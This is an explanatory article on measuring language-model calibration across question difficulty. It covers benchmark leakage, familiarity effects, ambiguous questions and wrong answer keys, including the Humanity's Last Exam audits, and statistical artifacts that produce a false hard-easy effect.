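*FictionalQA* (2025) generated 7,500 questions from invented documents and had a model try each one twice, once "blind" with only the question and once with the document. A question that the model answers correctly blind can be answered by guessing or from ordinary knowledge, so a calibration study should drop it. The study should not drop every question that the model fails with the document, because that would remove the hardest questions.

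The main drawback of invented facts is that they change the task. The model has to find the fact in a supplied text or learn it through extra training, so the study measures reading or reasoning rather than recall of ordinary knowledge. *PhantomBench* (2026) avoids supplying a text by asking about plausible terms and names that do not exist, after checking that they are absent from a web-scale corpus. The correct response is to say that the term or name is unknown. This tests misplaced confidence well, but it can't show how well a model recalls facts of varying difficulty.

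### Reworded questions and leaked benchmarks

A model may have been trained on the exact test question, a problem called benchmark leakage or contamination. *Infini-gram mini* (2025) searched a large public training corpus for benchmark questions and flagged 27.7% of MMLU and 16.2% of its harder successor, MMLU-Pro, as contaminated. If a study used these as its easy and hard sets, the sets would differ in leakage as well as difficulty. In ARC, a school science test, the flagged shares of the easy and hard parts were nearly equal, at 32.3% and 32.6%.

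*LeakScale* (Singh, 2026) found that rewording questions, an easy remedy, leaves intact much of a model's advantage of having seen them. Singh created 2,048 programming tasks with four options each. The right option depended on an arbitrary pairing of a code with a value, which a model could not work out from the task. Singh then trained two versions of each model on the pairings, each on a different half of the tasks, so that only one version had seen the answer to any given task.

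| Form of the task | Gain in accuracy from having seen the answer |
|---|---|
| Original | 3.2 to 10.7 points |
| Reworded | 3.2 to 10.3 points |
| Restructured, with the same solution | 2.8 to 5.6 points |

The versions that had not seen the answer stayed at about 25%, which is chance level, so general ability cannot explain the gains. But the experiment did not measure confidence. Leakage shrinks the calibration gap if it raises accuracy more than confidence, and widens it if it raises confidence more.

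Leakage can also affect hard questions more than easy ones. *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (2025) compared a model trained on clean data with one whose training data also included six benchmarks. The second model scored 10.8 points higher on average. It scored 40.0% on AIME 2025, compared with 21.7% for the first, but both scored 77.5% on the easier AMC 2023. These test sets are small, so the difference is imprecise. If leakage in a calibration study mainly raised accuracy on hard questions, and confidence rose less than accuracy, it would hide overconfidence on those questions.

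Tests for leakage have different weaknesses:

- **Searching training data.** An exact search misses paraphrases and translations. A match in a public corpus also does not prove that the tested model trained on that text.
- **Altering the questions.** *Silicon Bureaucracy and AI Test-Oriented Education* (2026) deleted, rewrote and perturbed parts of benchmark questions. On a clean benchmark, damaged questions should not consistently produce better results than the originals, yet they often did. The paper suggests that fragments triggered memories of the benchmark, although a rewrite might also help by making a question clearer.
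- **Reading the model's reasoning.** Keeping only the LifeEval answers with no sign of the life tables cost Michael and colleagues about half their sample, and memories that a model didn't mention could still slip through.

If a test flags some questions as possibly leaked, the researcher can report the calibration trend with and without them. The trend is more credible if it changes little, but unflagged questions may still have leaked.

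### When unfamiliarity is the difficulty

Adjusting for familiarity is a serious problem when familiarity causes the difficulty. A question such as "Who directed this film?" involves almost no reasoning, so its difficulty depends mainly on how well the model learned the fact. Comparing only equally familiar questions of this kind removes most of the differences in difficulty that the study set out to examine.

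Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) give evidence for this view in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*. They tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. They checked whether a model had stored a fact by giving it the original passage, cut off just before the answer, and whether it could recall the fact by asking questions without the passage.

Gemini 3 Pro had stored 94.5% of facts from the least visited fifth of pages and 99.5% of those from the most visited fifth. When it answered without writing out its reasoning, it recalled 63.3% of the stored rare facts and 84.6% of the stored popular ones. Rarity therefore makes recall harder even when the model has stored the fact. Reasoning reduced the difference in recall from about 21 points to 12.5, so the difficulty caused by rarity also depends on whether the model reasons before answering.

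Whether to adjust for familiarity depends on what the study claims. A user who wants to know whether to trust a model on hard trivia needs the unadjusted trend, because rare facts are part of what makes the trivia hard. In the first worked example, the hard questions do have a gap of 21 points. But a study would need to compare questions of equal familiarity before concluding that hard but familiar questions have the same gap, or that models are more overconfident on questions simply because they need more reasoning.

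Two measures of familiarity are fixed before the model responds: the popularity of a question's subject and how often that subject appears with the correct answer. The popularity of the model's own answer depends on the response, so difficulty may affect it. For example, a model that can't recall a player's birthplace may name a big city. Adjusting for the answer's popularity could therefore remove part of the effect of difficulty, even in a study that rightly adjusts for the other two measures.

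Some facts can be asked about in two directions, which changes the difficulty but not how often the names involved appear together. "Where did Oasis play their first gig?" and "Which band played their first gig at the Boardwalk club?" are about the same pair of names. Calderon and colleagues call the second a reverse question, because its answer comes first in the source text. Without reasoning, GPT-5 recalled 82.9% of stored facts when asked in the original direction and 74% in reverse. Comparing the model's confidence in the two directions would show whether its calibration worsens when recall gets harder for a reason other than rarity. The control is incomplete, because Oasis is much more famous than the club and the two questions prompt different wrong guesses.

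## Separating difficulty from ambiguity and wrong answer keys

A question can look hard even when solvers know everything they need to answer it, because it has more than one defensible answer or its answer key is wrong. The scoring can then count a good answer as an error, which lowers measured accuracy without changing the model's confidence.

### How ambiguity passes for difficulty

*AmbigQA* (Min, Michael and colleagues, 2020) studied questions that people had typed into Google. One was "When did harry potter and the sorcerer's stone movie come out?" The film premiered in London on 4 November 2001 and reached cinemas on 16 November.

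Suppose 20 people know both dates, the key lists only 16 November, and 8 of the 20 give the date of the premiere. The solve rate is 60%, even though everyone knew both dates. Disagreement is 0.4, and an IRT model fitted to these results would give the question a higher difficulty than one that everybody solved. Expert ratings may also differ, because a rater who thinks of only one date will find the question easier than one who notices both. As with the capital of Georgia, a confident "4 November" then looks like overconfidence on a hard question.

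This kind of ambiguity is common. Min and colleagues found more than one answer for 51% of the questions in their development set and 56% in their test set, which contains a larger share of difficult questions. The difference is small, but a difference in this direction produces a false calibration trend. In a sample of 100 questions, the most frequent cause was an event that could mean several things (39%), like the release of the film. Another 23% involved names shared by several people or things. Often the ambiguity became visible only after a search of Wikipedia, so a quick reading will miss much of it.

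Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of vague wording more directly in *Mind the Ambiguity*. They had GPT-4o rewrite clear questions from three medical question sets by leaving out clinical details, blurring descriptions or adding mild contradictions. Language models were less accurate on the vague versions. Both versions of each question cover the same topic, so a change of subject can't explain the drop. But once details are removed, the original answer may no longer follow from the question, so some of the "errors" may be reasonable answers to the vague version.

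### Predicting errors on ambiguous questions

Ambiguity also weakens the link between uncertainty and error. *The Role of Ambiguity in Error Prediction via Uncertainty Quantification* (Staliūnaitė, Bishop and Vlachos, 2026) tested six uncertainty measures on the question sets AmbigQA, TriviaQA and NCQA (a small set of yes/no questions on which the evidence conflicts). The measures predicted errors better on clear questions than on ambiguous ones.

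One of the six, semantic entropy, is the entropy of sampled answers grouped by meaning. It works well for "How many lines are there in a sonnet?", which has one answer, but "How many levels are there in Pac-Man?" has two, 256 in total or 21 before the game stops getting harder. A predictor based on semantic entropy gave the Pac-Man answer a 73.8% chance of being wrong because it treated variety among the samples as a sign of error.

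Staliūnaitė and colleagues estimate that about 16% of TriviaQA questions are ambiguous, although researchers usually treat the dataset as unambiguous. The estimate is uncertain because a Qwen model supplied the labels and the reported accuracies fit a much higher share. For instance, Llama 3.1 8B scored 85.7% on clear questions, 79.9% on ambiguous ones and 82.9% overall, which is possible only if about 48% of the scored questions were labelled ambiguous.

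Adding an estimate of ambiguity improved error prediction, measured by a score that is 0 if a method withholds answers at random and 1 if it withholds every wrong answer first. For Qwen3-14B with semantic entropy, the score rose from 0.42 to 0.51 on AmbigQA and from 0.64 to 0.76 on TriviaQA. Using the actual ambiguity labels instead raised it only to 0.47 and 0.67, so part of the estimate's gain probably comes from information other than ambiguity.

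### A proof that probabilities alone are not enough

Tomov, Fuchsgruber and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Certainty*, explain mathematically why uncertainty measures work on clear questions and can fail on ambiguous ones. They compare the model's probabilities for the possible answers with the true probabilities, and define the model's error as the divergence between the two:

error = Σ true probability × log(true probability / model's probability)

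If a question has only one correct answer, that answer's true probability is 1, and the error is −log(the model's probability for that answer). High entropy guarantees a substantial error. For example, a model that spreads its probability evenly over four answers gives the correct one only 25%. The error can also be large when entropy is low, since the model may put most of its probability on a wrong answer, but this must be rare if the model's average error is small and its entropy is often low.

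These guarantees no longer hold when a question has several valid answers. Suppose a model gives two answers 50% each. The error is zero if both are equally valid and log 2 if only one is correct. The model's probabilities are the same either way, so no formula that uses them alone can distinguish the two cases. Tomov and colleagues prove that the same problem arises for any probabilities over any number of answers.

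Testing this required true probabilities for real questions, which were estimated from how often Wikipedia states each answer. For "What is the name of one princess in Frozen?", this gave 67% for Elsa and 33% for Anna. The table shows how often each measure correctly ranked two questions by the size of their error, where 0.5 is chance. The ranges cover six models, except in the second row, where they cover two combinations of three models each.

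| Measure | TriviaQA, treated as unambiguous | MAQA, 468 questions | AmbigQA, 2,553 questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.73–0.91 | 0.52–0.59 | 0.57–0.67 |
| Disagreement among three models | 0.85–0.87 | 0.50–0.51 | 0.58–0.60 |
| Linear probe on activations | 0.65–0.75 | 0.57–0.65 | 0.56–0.59 |

The drop is large, but a model can have high "error" here without giving a wrong answer. A model that always says "Elsa" is always right, yet its error is infinite because it gives Anna no probability. The near-chance results therefore don't show that confidence is useless for telling right answers from wrong ones. Staliūnaitė and colleagues scored answers as right or wrong in the usual way, and the measures kept much of their value.

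### Several correct answers

Confidence measured by agreement falls when a model spreads its samples over several correct answers, as happened with Llama 3.1 70B. Wang and colleagues illustrate this with headache remedies. Asked for the active ingredient in Tylenol, a model answers "acetaminophen" in 18 of 20 samples, so its confidence is 0.9. Asked for any over-the-counter headache drug, it answers "acetaminophen" 6 times and "ibuprofen" 12 times. 18 of the 20 samples are still correct, but its confidence in acetaminophen is only 0.3.

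The distortion is larger for more capable models. Agreement fell by 15.4 points for Llama 3.1 70B and by 5.6 points for the 8B version between questions with one correct answer and questions with six, probably because the larger model can produce more of the correct answers. Mixing such questions in one study could make the larger model wrongly appear more underconfident than the smaller one.

Mixing questions with different numbers of correct answers also harms discrimination. For the 70B model, the AUROC of agreement was 0.80 on questions with one answer and 0.75 on a mixture of questions with one, two, four and six. Wang and colleagues tested 15 existing methods and then proposed adding up the probabilities of all the sampled answers instead of relying on the most common one. This raised the AUROC on the mixture only slightly, to 0.77. Another method showed the model several candidate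 answers and asked whether its own was true. Its average confidence stayed at about 88% however many correct answers there were, but its accuracy was only 48% to 62%, so this method replaced underconfidence with overconfidence.

### How wrong keys create a false trend

Suppose a model gives every answer 90% confidence and is right on 90% of easy questions and 90% of hard ones, so its calibration gap is zero for both. Now suppose 2% of the easy questions and 20% of the hard ones have wrong answer keys, and a wrong key never matches the model's answer. The model is then marked correct only when both its answer and the key are right.

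| Questions | Confidence | True accuracy | Correct keys | Measured accuracy | Measured gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 0.90 | 0.90 | 98% | 0.90 × 0.98 = 0.882 | +0.018 |
| Hard | 0.90 | 0.90 | 80% | 0.90 × 0.80 = 0.720 | +0.180 |

The study would report that overconfidence is ten times as large on hard questions, although the model is perfectly calibrated on both sets. Some of the model's wrong answers could match the wrong keys, but even if all of its wrong answers on the miskeyed hard questions did, measured accuracy would rise by only 0.20 × 0.10 = 0.02, and the gap would still be 0.16.

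Even a carefully made benchmark can have wrong keys for 20% of its hard questions. If 50 of 1,000 questions have wrong keys and a strong panel is marked wrong on nearly all of them, sorting by solve rate puts them at the hard end. They make up 5% of the benchmark but could be half of its hardest tenth.

*From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) gives a general formula for imperfect human marking, and it applies equally to imperfect keys:

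measured accuracy = s × true accuracy + f × (1 − true accuracy)

Here s is the chance that the scoring accepts a correct answer, and f is the chance that it accepts a wrong one. Rearranging gives:

true accuracy = (measured accuracy − f) / (s − f)

For the hard questions above, s is 0.80 and f is 0, so true accuracy is 0.72 / 0.80 = 0.90.

The correction needs separate values of s and f for each level of difficulty. If the study has equal numbers of easy and hard questions and applies the average wrong-key rate of 11% to both, the corrected accuracy is 0.99 on easy questions and 0.81 on hard ones. The model then seems underconfident by 9 points on easy questions and overconfident by 9 points on hard ones, a hard-easy effect produced entirely by the correction.

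### How generous scoring hides a real trend

Scoring can also be too lenient. Suppose a model is well calibrated on 100 easy questions. The hard set has 60 clear questions, on which the model is overconfident by 20 points, and 40 ambiguous ones. The scoring accepts any answer to an ambiguous question that fits some reading of it, and the model's answers always do.

| Questions | Number | Confidence | Measured accuracy | Gap |
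|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy, all clear | 100 | 80% | 80% | 0 |
| Hard, clear | 60 | 80% | 60% | +20 points |
| Hard, ambiguous | 40 | 70% | 100% | −30 points |
| All hard | 100 | 76% | 76% | 0 |

The gap is zero on both the easy and the hard set, so the study finds no trend. But the model would still be overconfident by 20 points on clear, hard questions. If only the intended reading counted as correct, and the model answered according to that reading in half of the ambiguous cases, the gap on those cases would also be +20 points, and the study would find a trend.

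This effect is strong in NCQA, where the answer key accepts both yes and no for some questions, such as "Were the Middle Ages the Dark Ages?" All five models that Staliūnaitė and colleagues tested scored 100% on such questions. Llama 3.1 8B scored 85% on the whole test set but only 17% on the clear questions. These figures imply that only 18 of the 100 questions were clear, so the 17% is very imprecise, but the overall score is clearly a poor measure of how well the model answers clear questions.

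### Checks before the analysis

Researchers can catch most ambiguous questions and wrong answer keys before they look at any confidence figures. The first step is to have at least two people who know the subject answer each question independently, without seeing the key, and write down how they interpreted the question and what they assumed. If they agree with each other but not with the key, the key is probably wrong. If they disagree with each other, their notes help show whether the question is ambiguous or just hard.

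Raters can agree and still be wrong. *Wrong with Confidence* (2026), a study of overconfidence in language models, had raters label each reply as correct, incorrect or abstained. Many replies only asked for missing information, such as "which team do you mean?", and should have counted as abstentions. In the data that two raters both labelled, they marked all 19 such replies as incorrect. The researchers later reviewed 468 replies and changed 247 to abstentions, 238 of which were replies to underspecified questions. Leaving them as errors would have lowered accuracy mainly on ambiguous questions.

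The next step is to list every accepted answer and the reading that leads to it. One person is rarely enough to find them all. Min and colleagues had two people search for answers to each development question and a third review the results. For each training question, they used one person and no reviewer. They found several answers for 47% of the training questions, compared with 51% of the development questions, and suspect that single searchers missed some answers.

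Rewriting an ambiguous question so that it has only one answer is often better than adding accepted answers to the key. For example, a question about when a film came out could ask when it came out in cinemas. Adding answers only makes the scoring fairer, while rewriting also makes it clear to the model what it has to be confident about. Researchers who must keep the original wording can report results under both a strict key and a generous one.

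Ambiguity labels and difficulty ratings should come from different people, or at least from separate sessions. Someone who has just struggled with a question may call it ambiguous when it is only hard, and someone who sees two readings may rate it as hard. Labellers should judge whether a well-informed person could defend a different answer, not how many people would get it right. Automatic labels are not yet a good substitute. The classifier that Staliūnaitė and colleagues trained on models' uncertainty detected ambiguity with an AUROC of about 0.73 on AmbigQA and 0.62 on TriviaQA.

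With these labels, the researcher can calculate the calibration trend separately for clear and ambiguous questions, as with familiar and unfamiliar ones. The trend on clear questions is better evidence about difficulty, but people who build products for the public may care more about the trend on ambiguous ones, because their users often ask vague questions.

The last check is to audit the questions that all strong models are marked wrong on. These questions may be extremely hard, but a wrong key produces the same pattern. A negative slope in an IRT fit is a related warning sign. The auditor needs to see the models' answers as well as their scores, because a wrong key is more likely when several strong models give the same unlisted answer than when they give different ones. Agreement still doesn't prove the key is wrong, since models share mistakes.

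### Audits of Humanity's Last Exam

The best-studied example is Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), a set of 2,500 expert-level questions. *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti et al., 2025) reported accuracies of 3% to 13% and calibration errors of 73% to 89% for eight models, using a measure that resembles ECE but gives more weight to large gaps between confidence and accuracy. Questions went to human reviewers only if leading models had failed them. A question with a wrong key can pass this filter because a model that answers it correctly is marked wrong.

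Ríos (2025) reports in *About accuracy in Humanity's Last Exam* that the research organisation FutureHouse used an AI research tool and independent experts to check 321 of the exam's text-only chemistry and biology questions. Published literature contradicted about 30% of the official answers and supported about 50%. The other 20% depended on interpretation. According to The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*, the exam's reviewers had spent only a few minutes on each question and did not have to check its accuracy in full. The exam's organisers later did their own check and found an error rate of 18%.

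Errors on this scale do not account for the original result, in which the model o1 had an accuracy of 8.0% and a calibration error of 83%. Even if 30% of the keys were wrong and o1 had answered all of those questions correctly, its accuracy would have been only 38%, and it would probably still have been very overconfident.

Answer keys matter much more for stronger models. Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) audited all of Humanity's Last Exam in *HLE-Verified*. Outside experts judged each question and answer, several strong models attempted each question eight times, and internal experts made the final decision. This process confirmed 668 questions without changes. For questions with repairable flaws, two teams of experts independently proposed corrections and a final group of experts chose or combined them, producing 1,143 revised questions. The remaining 689 stayed uncertain.

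The most common fault in the answer keys was that they were wrong. One key placed the cause of a patient's eye-muscle paralysis in the wrong part of the brainstem. Another question was about how often a language model accepts text drafted by an identical copy of itself. The answer in the key was less than always, because of small differences in hardware calculations, but in theory the model always accepts it.

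The table compares results before and after the corrections. "Revised" covers text-only questions whose wording or answer changed.

| Model | Accuracy, revised | Calibration error, revised | Accuracy, all questions | Calibration error, all questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 14% → 52% | 63 → 28 | 33% → 43% | 45 → 36 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 20% → 50% | 59 → 27 | 39% → 47% | 40 → 32 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 19% → 49% | 74 → 45 | 40% → 48% | 56 → 49 |
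| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 8% → 47% | 70 → 28 | 25% → 36% | 56 → 46 |

Before the corrections, the revised questions looked much harder than the rest of the exam. Afterwards, all four models did better on them than on the exam as a whole, some slightly and others clearly. A difficulty scale based on the original scores would have wrongly rated many of these questions as hard.

Confidence changed much less than accuracy. On questions with faulty wording, the models' average confidence rose by 2 to 11 points after the repair, which suggests that the faults had lowered it somewhat. A wrong key can't affect a model's confidence, because the model never sees the key.

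These gains may be somewhat too large because language models helped find suspicious questions and propose corrections, so errors that the auditors shared with the models could have entered the new keys. Zhai and colleagues tried to limit this by leaving the final decision to experts and not treating agreement among models as proof. The uncertain questions are concentrated in physics, engineering and the humanities, so dropping them would change the mix of subjects as well as the quality of the keys. A calibration study should therefore report the trend with and without them.

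### Why auditing only the failures is biased

An audit that covers only the questions marked wrong will miss cases where a wrong key gives the model credit for a wrong answer. This can happen when the key and the model's answer reflect the same popular misconception.

Suppose a model answers 100 hard questions with an average confidence of 70%. The answer key is correct for 90 of the questions, and the model gets 55 of those right. Of the ten questions with wrong keys, the model answers five correctly but is marked wrong. Its answers to the other five are wrong but match the key, so they are marked correct.

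| Audit | Accuracy | Calibration gap |
|---|---|---|
| None | 60% | +10 points |
| Failures only | 65% | +5 points |
| All questions | 60% | +10 points |

Here the two kinds of error cancel, so the original figure was right. Auditing only the failures removes just the errors that lowered the model's score, which halves its apparent overconfidence. This bias also tends to grow with difficulty, because harder sets contain more failures to audit, and it can therefore flatten a real calibration trend.

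Auditing every question avoids this but is expensive. A cheaper design audits random samples of both successes and failures at each difficulty level, with auditors who don't know which is which. *RealCompanion* (2026), a benchmark on understanding people from long conversations, shows why the sample should include cases that don't look suspicious. An AI model flagged doubtful explanations attached to the reference answers, and manual review confirmed 34 of 40 flagged cases and found no fault in 50 unflagged ones. Finding no faults in those 50 is reassuring, but the true fault rate among unflagged cases could still be as high as about 6%.

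If auditors check some groups of labels more heavily than others, they need to weight the results by group size. *On the Reliability of CyberGym Evaluation* (2026) describes an audit of a cybersecurity benchmark in which two rounds of AI review had agreed on the labels for 1,400 tasks. The researchers rechecked 90 of these labels, sampling suspicious groups more heavily, and found two errors. The raw error rate is 2/90, or 2.2%. But both errors came from a sample of 25 tasks in a group of 149, so the weighted estimate is (149 / 1,400) × (2 / 25) = 0.85%, or about 12 wrong labels. The researchers do not treat this as an upper limit, because groups with no errors found may still contain some.

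## False trends from selecting and grouping questions

Researchers can create a false trend by the way they choose or sort questions, even when the answer keys are correct, the wording is clear and the subjects are equally familiar. Suppose a model gives 70% confidence on each of 100 questions and gets 70 right, so it is calibrated. A researcher then calls the 30 questions it missed "hard" and the other 70 "easy". Confidence is 0.70 in both groups, but accuracy is 0 on the hard questions and 1 on the easy ones, so the calibration gap (confidence minus accuracy) is +0.70 for the hard group and −0.30 for the easy group.

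Few researchers would openly sort questions by whether the tested model answered them correctly, but weaker versions of this are common. A study may rank topics by the tested model's own accuracy, or use a benchmark whose makers kept only questions that models had failed. The same wrong answers then make the questions count as hard and make the model look overconfident on them.

### Accuracy on both sides of the comparison

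Merkle (2009), in *The disutility of the hard-easy effect in choice confidence*, worked out when a hard-easy effect must appear. A judge, meaning a person or model that states confidence, takes several tests. Merkle counts it as a hard-easy effect if accuracy and the calibration gap have a negative covariance across the tests, which means that the gap tends to be larger where accuracy is lower. The derivation takes three steps:

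1. The gap is confidence minus accuracy, so cov(accuracy, gap) = cov(accuracy, confidence) − cov(accuracy, accuracy).
2. The covariance of a quantity with itself is its variance, so cov(accuracy, gap) = cov(accuracy, confidence) − var(accuracy).
3. A covariance is the correlation times the two standard deviations (SD), so cov(accuracy, gap) = SD(accuracy) × [correlation × SD(confidence) − SD(accuracy)].

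A hard-easy effect appears if and only if correlation × SD(confidence) is smaller than SD(accuracy), where the correlation is between confidence and accuracy across tests. Because a correlation is never above 1, the effect always appears when confidence varies less from test to test than accuracy does. It can also appear when confidence varies more, if the correlation is low enough.

Dividing the covariance by var(accuracy) gives the slope of the gap against accuracy:

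slope = correlation × SD(confidence) / SD(accuracy) − 1

Suppose accuracy has a standard deviation of 10 points across tests, confidence has a standard deviation of 6 points, and their correlation is 0.5. Regressing the gap (confidence minus accuracy) on accuracy then gives a slope of 0.5 × 0.6 − 1 = −0.7, so the gap grows by an average of 7 points for every 10-point drop in accuracy. Even with a correlation of 0.8, confidence would need a standard deviation of at least 12.5 points to keep the gap from growing as accuracy falls.

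If confidence is unrelated to the questions, the correlation is zero and the slope is −1. Merkle's example is a student who rushes through a 45-minute experiment in three minutes and will show a hard-easy effect without any interesting bias.

### Why a perfectly calibrated judge shows the effect too

Suppose a model has a 70% chance of answering each question correctly and always gives 70% confidence. It takes many tests of 20 questions. The standard error of its score is √(0.7 × 0.3 / 20) = 0.102, so chance alone moves the score by about 10 percentage points.

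| Right answers out of 20 | Accuracy | Confidence | Calibration gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 60% | 70% | +10 points |
| 14 | 70% | 70% | 0 |
| 16 | 80% | 70% | −10 points |

When a model scores low on a test through bad luck, the test looks harder and the model looks more overconfident. Even if all the tests are equally hard and the model's confidence on every question equals its chance of being correct, the gap between confidence and accuracy differs by about 22 points between the lowest-scoring third of the tests and the highest-scoring third.

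If the tests differ in true difficulty, a perfect model's confidence follows those differences but not the luck in the scores. Its slope is then −(1 − reliability of the test scores). The table assumes that true accuracy averages 70% across tests, with a standard deviation of 10 points, and that all questions within a test are equally hard.

| Questions per test | Typical error from chance | Slope for a perfectly calibrated model |
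|---|---|---|
| 20 | 10 points | −0.50 |
| 200 | 3 points | −0.09 |
| 2,000 | 1 point | −0.01 |

Merkle also considered imperfect judges, whose stated confidence is their true chance of success plus a random error. In his main analysis, the tests differ in difficulty only by chance. For two-choice questions with true chances spread evenly between 50% and 100%, the effect is certain to appear unless the error has a variance of at least 0.167, a standard deviation of about 41 percentage points. Estimates of this variance from real experiments range from 0.015 to 0.03, a standard deviation of 12 to 17 points. In simulations that kept confidence between 0% and 100%, the effect was absent from only 146 of 353,495 datasets, and in all of those the judge was almost certain about nearly every question.

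The size of the slope in a hard-easy effect can be evidence of how good a judge is, though its sign is not. Merkle's conclusion that the effect reveals nothing about the judge is therefore too strong. A perfectly calibrated model would produce a slope of −0.5 on tests of 20 questions, but on tests of 2,000 questions that slope is far steeper than chance can explain. A study that plots the gap against the model's own accuracy should therefore compare its slope with the one expected from a calibrated model on tests of the same length.

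### Random error in confidence

Errors in the stated confidence can have a similar effect. Suppose a model has a 60% chance of being right on each of 100 questions and an 80% chance on each of another 100. It states the correct figure on 75 questions in each group and the other group's figure on the remaining 25.

| Grouped by | Group | Confidence | Accuracy | Calibration gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
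| True chance | 60% | 65% | 60% | +5 points |
| True chance | 80% | 75% | 80% | −5 points |
| Stated confidence | 60% | 60% | 65% | −5 points |
| Stated confidence | 80% | 80% | 75% | +5 points |

Grouping answers by true chance gives a hard-easy effect, with underconfidence at the top of the scale, but grouping the same answers by stated confidence gives overconfidence there. Erev et al. (1994), in *Simultaneous Overconfidence and Underconfidence*, reanalysed three studies and found both results in the same data. They explained the contradiction with a model in which random error alters people's true judgements before they report them.

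Harvey (1997) objected that supporters of this explanation seem to use "overconfidence" for something quite different from what psychologists had set out to explain. *Should observed overconfidence be dismissed as a statistical artifact?* (2000) is a critique published in the same journal as the original article. For someone deciding whether to trust an answer, the size of the error matters more than its source. In the example, confidence on the harder questions really is 5 points too high on average, and collecting more answers will not change that.

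### Limits of the confidence scale

Random error matters most near the ends of the scale, where it can go only one way. On two-choice questions, people state confidence between 50% and 100%. Variation in their answers can only make them overconfident if they know nothing and their accuracy is 50%, and only underconfident if they get everything right. Juslin and colleagues estimated the random error from almost 40,000 answers and found that this effect alone would produce a slope of −0.22, with overconfidence of about 6 points at 50% accuracy and underconfidence of about 6 points at 100%.

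The squeeze also helps explain why people switch from underconfidence to overconfidence at around 75% correct. Someone who spreads answers evenly over the scale has an average confidence of 75%, which matches their accuracy only if they get 75% of the answers right. By the same reasoning, the switch on four-option questions would come at about 62.5%, halfway between 25% and 100%.

The same limit applies to language models when researchers take confidence from token probabilities. Suppose a model can do no better than chance on a four-option question and assigns the options probabilities of 22%, 23%, 24% and 31%. It chooses the 31% option, which has a 25% chance of being right, so it is overconfident by 6 percentage points. Easy questions leave almost no room for overconfidence. Models averaged 96.2% accuracy on the school science set SciQ, so even 100% confidence on every answer would have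 given a gap of only 3.8 points.

Written answers remove the floor on confidence for hard questions, since a model can reasonably give 2% confidence. The ceiling remains in any format. A study can show the ceiling's effect by plotting the observed gap alongside the largest and smallest possible gaps at each level of accuracy.

### Questions that people choose for being tricky

Quiz writers like questions with surprising answers. For example, Rome is farther north than New York, and almost everyone gets this wrong. Gigerenzer, Hoffrage and Kleinbölting (1991), in *Probabilistic Mental Models*, argued that choosing such questions causes much of the overconfidence in psychology experiments.

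In their theory, people who don't know an answer rely on a clue that has usually worked. To decide which of two German cities is larger, someone might consider which one has a football team in the top national league. When only one of the two cities had a team, that city was larger 91% of the time. A person who relies on this clue and states 91% confidence is calibrated over all such pairs. But suppose a quiz writer starts with 100 of these pairs, nine of which are exceptions, and builds a test from those nine and 11 of the others. Accuracy falls to 11 out of 20, or 55%, while confidence stays at 91%, so the person looks 36 points overconfident.

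To test the theory, Gigerenzer and colleagues drew 25 cities at random from the 65 West German cities with more than 100,000 inhabitants. They asked 80 students about all 300 pairs of these cities, and also asked them 50 general-knowledge questions from an earlier study. A second experiment used 97 new students and a new random sample of cities.

| Experiment | Questions | Accuracy | Confidence | Calibration gap |
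|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | General knowledge | 52.9% | 66.7% | +13.8 points |
| 1 | Random city pairs | 71.7% | 70.8% | −0.9 points |
| 2 | General knowledge | 56.2% | 71.6% | +15.4 points |
| 2 | Random city pairs | 75.3% | 78.1% | +2.8 points |

To test whether the subject explained the difference, the researchers picked 50 of the city pairs that were as hard as the general-knowledge questions, and the overconfidence came back. This makes the subject an unlikely cause, but the researchers had selected these pairs because students got them wrong, much as in the example with the 30 missed questions. With 80 students per pair, though, chance moves a solve rate by only about 6 points, so most of the overconfidence came from pairs that repeatedly misled students, not from bad luck.

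The theory predicts that two random samples of questions will show no hard-easy effect even if one is much harder. In a letter-recognition experiment by Gideon Keren, accuracy was 63.5% when letters appeared briefly and 77.2% when they appeared for longer, and overconfidence was close to zero in both conditions. The theory also predicts that the effect will reverse if the easier set contains tricky questions and the harder one does not. Ronis and Yates found such a reversal when they compared general-knowledge questions with forecasts of upcoming basketball games, which nobody can select for their surprising results. The forecasts were harder, but people were less overconfident about them. Merkle replies that comparing two tests is not enough to establish or refute a trend.

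### What remains after correction

Juslin and colleagues tested these ideas on a larger scale by reviewing 130 sets of results on two-choice general-knowledge questions. For 35 of them, the original researchers had drawn the questions at random from a defined population, such as all the countries in the world. For the other 95, they had chosen the questions some other way or did not describe how they chose them.

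| | Selected questions | Random questions |
|---|---|---|
| Average confidence | 73% | 73% |
| Average accuracy | 64% | 72% |
| Calibration gap | +9 points | +1 point |
| Gap on sets matched at about 65% accuracy | +10 points | +5 points |

Confidence was the same for selected and random questions, but accuracy was lower on the selected ones. The matched sets show that selection matters beyond its effect on difficulty, and that some overconfidence remained on hard random questions.

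The hard-easy effect still appeared in both selected and random questions, with slopes of −0.72 and −0.53 respectively. Juslin and colleagues then corrected 17 of their own random sets. To account for the scale limits, they removed the slope that random error in confidence would produce. To avoid counting chance errors in accuracy twice, they used a method from *Overconfidence* by Klayman, Soll and colleagues (1999). They split each set in half, measured difficulty on one half and the gap between confidence and accuracy on the other, and then swapped the halves.

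| Correction | Slope | 95% margin |
|---|---|---|
| None | −0.63 | ±0.31 |
| Scale limits | −0.41 | ±0.31 |
| Chance errors in accuracy | −0.42 | ±0.27 |
| Both | −0.20 | ±0.27 |

Juslin and colleagues conclude that the corrections nearly eliminate the effect, but the data are also compatible with a moderate effect, since the last range runs from −0.47 to +0.07. Each set is counted twice in the last two rows, so the real uncertainty is probably larger. Splitting the questions flattens any true slope a little, because half a set measures difficulty less reliably than a full set. In their own experiments, Klayman and colleagues found that overconfidence differed between subjects but did not depend on difficulty.

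### Chance and missing information

Suppose a model has a 50% chance of correctly answering each of 50 hard questions and a 90% chance for each of 50 easy ones. It can't tell the two kinds apart and gives 70% confidence on every question. Its overall accuracy is 70%, so it is calibrated on the whole set, but it is overconfident by 20 percentage points on the hard questions and underconfident by 20 points on the easy ones.

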